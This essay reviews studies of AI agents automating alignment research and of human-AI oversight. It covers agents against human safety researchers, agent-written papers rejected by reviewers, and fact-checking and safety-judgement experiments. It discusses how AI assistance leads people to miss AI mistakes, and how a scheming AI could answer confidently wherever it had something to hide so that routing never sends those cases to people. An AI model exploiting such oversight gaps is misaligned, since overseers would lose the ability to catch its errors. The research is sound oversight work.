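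For a human comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods for seven of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas in total and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The comparison was not fair to the human researchers, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good and each measurement had a typical error of three points, the highest measurement would exceed the true value by about eight points by chance. Anthropic's summary makes the gap look even wider by comparing the agents' 85% on deception with the researchers'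 20%, which is the average of six proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

### Whether a human idea helped the agents

To test whether agents still need people, which a comparison between people and agents can't show, Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets used the same failures and models. Agents given a human idea had to carry it out faithfully before improving it, but could abandon it if another method clearly won after a fair trial.

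Both sets of runs reached similar scores. The human ideas therefore produced no detectable synergy, since the agents did about as well alone.

A second test on jailbreaks had the same result. Seven teams of agents started with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by the whole team, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams given no idea finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error. Giving a team five different ideas made its early attempts more varied, but the added variety was gone after about 20 methods.

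The human ideas may have added little because the agents already had most of what was in them. Before each run, other agents wrote a survey of the relevant research, which the agents in both sets of runs could read. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. AI judges rated the human ideas as no more novel than the agents' winning methods on the two failures for which the study reports this comparison.

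The April study seems to point the other way, because some human direction helped there. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human baseline. In that study, people helped by spreading out the search rather than by knowing which idea was best. The April comparison involved only one team of each kind, so it is weaker evidence than the 60 runs in August.

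The August experiment tested one form of human help, a written idea given at the start of a task that already had a score. Nobody watched the runs and redirected them when they went wrong. With 30 runs of each kind across seven failures, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. People had already decided which failures were worth fixing, chosen the benchmarks and written the rules against cheating, so the experiment can't show how well agents would choose a problem, build a benchmark for it, or work on something that has no score.

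### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.8, the model that did very well in August, on research with no automatic score. The tests used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data.

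For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed it. The original papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' research decisions were much worse than their engineering. Both began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original researchers, then rejected them after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but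 stopped after five. Each used less than half of its budget for model use.

The agents also received plenty of criticism but used it poorly. They had access to AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about 15 rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although addressing the criticism required a new design.

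Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the software or the choice of model caused them. But two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The result applies to agents in mid-2026 and may not last. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more questions with newer models.

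The two studies of Opus 4.8 fit Ashby's account of selection. When the agents had a score, they could try 150 methods and keep the best, so it hardly mattered that most of their ideas were mediocre. Without a score, they had to judge whether an idea had failed or had only been poorly tested, and they judged badly. The agents' software and instructions also differed between the studies, so the missing score may not explain the whole difference in results.

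### How much faster alignment researchers work

All of these experiments measure agents working mostly alone. Whether alignment research keeps up with capability research also depends on how much AI speeds up alignment researchers, but nobody appears to have published a trial or survey that measures this. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports on a 2022 survey, but that survey was meant to find out which tools to build for these researchers.

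The nearest evidence covers technical workers in general. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent thought that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher may build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but the chart may hardly matter to the project.

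Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated their gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

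A better survey would ask safety and capability teams at the same companies the same questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such a comparison. The answers would still be self-reports, but if both groups exaggerated by about the same proportion, the ratio of their answers would be informative.

Chen and colleagues give another reason AI may help capability research more than alignment research. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour. More serious failures may appear only when an AI system works by itself for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them.

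### When ideas are cheap and judgement is scarce

Even if agents can produce many ideas, someone still has to check which ones are sound. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used to train the models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960 and produce about 150 methods, or roughly $6 per method. If an expert spent an hour checking each method, checking it would cost more than 20 times as much as producing it. At that rate, checking all 1,601 methods the agents proposed would take one expert about 40 weeks of full-time work.

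A good score removes most of this burden, because people then need to examine only the highest-scoring methods. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. So far they have found the agents' methods much quicker to understand than to invent. They think this could change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents might then find methods that work for reasons nobody can understand.

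Where no score exists, people have to judge the research itself, and they often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. AI reviewers might help, but nobody gave the ones that rejected the two agent-written papers a good paper for comparison, so they may have been rejecting everything.

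Oversight is worth studying alongside automated research because, as agents produce more, more depends on whether AI can help people find mistakes in AI outputs. In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable language model answered questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. This synergy has become harder to achieve because models have improved greatly since then.

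### Evidence or verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the fact-checking of AI-written sentences, which AI companies already pay people to do. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini models had given to users, and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, collected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people, recruited online and not chosen for fact-checking skill, averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among them reached 80.6%.

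The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because the people's advantage of about 11 points applied to only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

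Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's work. Most kinds of help made no significant difference on the hard sentences. The exception was showing people the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict, which raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right explains the difference. When it was right, people who saw only the evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the two groups scored 64.0% and 61.5%, which could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, so their gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

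One possible explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an answer one already has in mind. Someone who has read "inaccurate" may treat the quotations below it as support for that verdict, while someone who hasn't seen a verdict has to work out what the quotations show. As this explanation would predict, showing people two opposing AI arguments stopped them from following the AI when it was wrong, but it also stopped them from benefiting when the AI was right. Alternatively, people may have accepted a verdict that looked well supported to save effort. The experiment measured their answers, not how they reached them, so it can't separate the two explanations.

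The combined system reached 91.3% when the people judging the hard sentences had evidence to help them. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the assisted ratings were collected later and the pool of raters included people who had done the task before. In a further round, unassisted people had improved to an average of 82.7%, and combining their judgements with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore hinder the experienced people whose judgement an overseer most needs.

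Sending only uncertain cases to people also misses the mistakes that the AI makes confidently. From the reported accuracies, the AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were on the 280 sentences that people checked. It was confident about the other 125, so no person would have seen them. Missing such mistakes may be acceptable for ordinary factual errors, but it is a serious weakness if an AI system might be scheming, because such a system could learn to give consistent answers wherever it had something to hide.

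### Assistance that hides mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues published a much broader test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, in October 2026. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering tasks such as spotting deception by an AI, deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe and checking facts. They kept only tasks on which both people and AI made many mistakes. In all, 416 people gave 35,613 judgements.

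The researchers combined the answers of three people on each item, and these committees were right 62.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. A perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right 78.0% of the time. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the items, and only Claude was right on 15.5%, so a method would have had to pick the right answer on more than 55% of these items to beat Claude.

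The human answers were also more useful as a check than a second AI's. On the items set aside for testing, picking the right answer whenever either Sonnet or Google's Gemini gave it would have scored 74.9%. Doing the same with one of the models and the people would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%. The two models shared more mistakes with each other than either did with the people.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each and no indication of which it rated highest. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. The committees scored 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second, close to their 62.5% without help.

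These averages hide a large change in which questions people got right. The table applies the reported rates for the first method to 100 typical items.

| | Committee without help | Committee with Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was right (65 items) | 50 | 55 |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong (35 items) | 13 | 7 |
| Total right | 62.5 | 62 |
| Perfect choice between committee and Sonnet | 78 | 72 |

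With the first method, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong. With the second, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong. This exchange is bad for oversight because the five extra right answers are ones that Sonnet already had, while the six lost ones were chances to catch it in a mistake. On detailed plans that were unsafe, the committees' accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second, although they became better at recognising safe plans.

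On one of the deception datasets, Sonnet's top-ranked answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. In those cases, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, though picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. They didn't know how Sonnet had ranked the answers, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the reasons Sonnet gave for its top answer were more persuasive, or perhaps the same features of the question misled both Sonnet and the people.

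The comparison between people with and without help is observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and it doesn't prove that the assistance caused the change. Each method also used a different model, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or the model mattered more. On two of the datasets, the assistants could not search the web but the comparison models could, so people there received worse advice than the AI's score suggests. This may have contributed to a fall of 26 points on one set of factual questions. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the AI's reasoning and verdict, which makes it more likely that the effect is real.

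Letting a program choose between the people and the AI did not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of assistance. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, the combined answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the people or the AI, whichever did better. Some combinations beat both, but no method did so consistently.

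Routing needs a confidence score that is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and agreement within the human committee was higher for the right one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jain's fact-checker had a more informative score, perhaps because its developers trained it for a single task and ran it 50 times on each sentence. This result may not carry over to a mixed collection of safety tasks.

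Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence before any verdict, or asking for their own judgement first, and want both tested on cases where the AI is confidently wrong. Such tests would still be quite unlike reviewing research, because the people in both oversight studies judged short items with known answers, and a person reviewing an agent's research paper has no answer key. The reviewers who confidently rejected the two agent-written papers had worked on the same questions for months. If reliable checking takes that much preparation, people will save far less time than they might expect from an agent that finishes a paper in six days.
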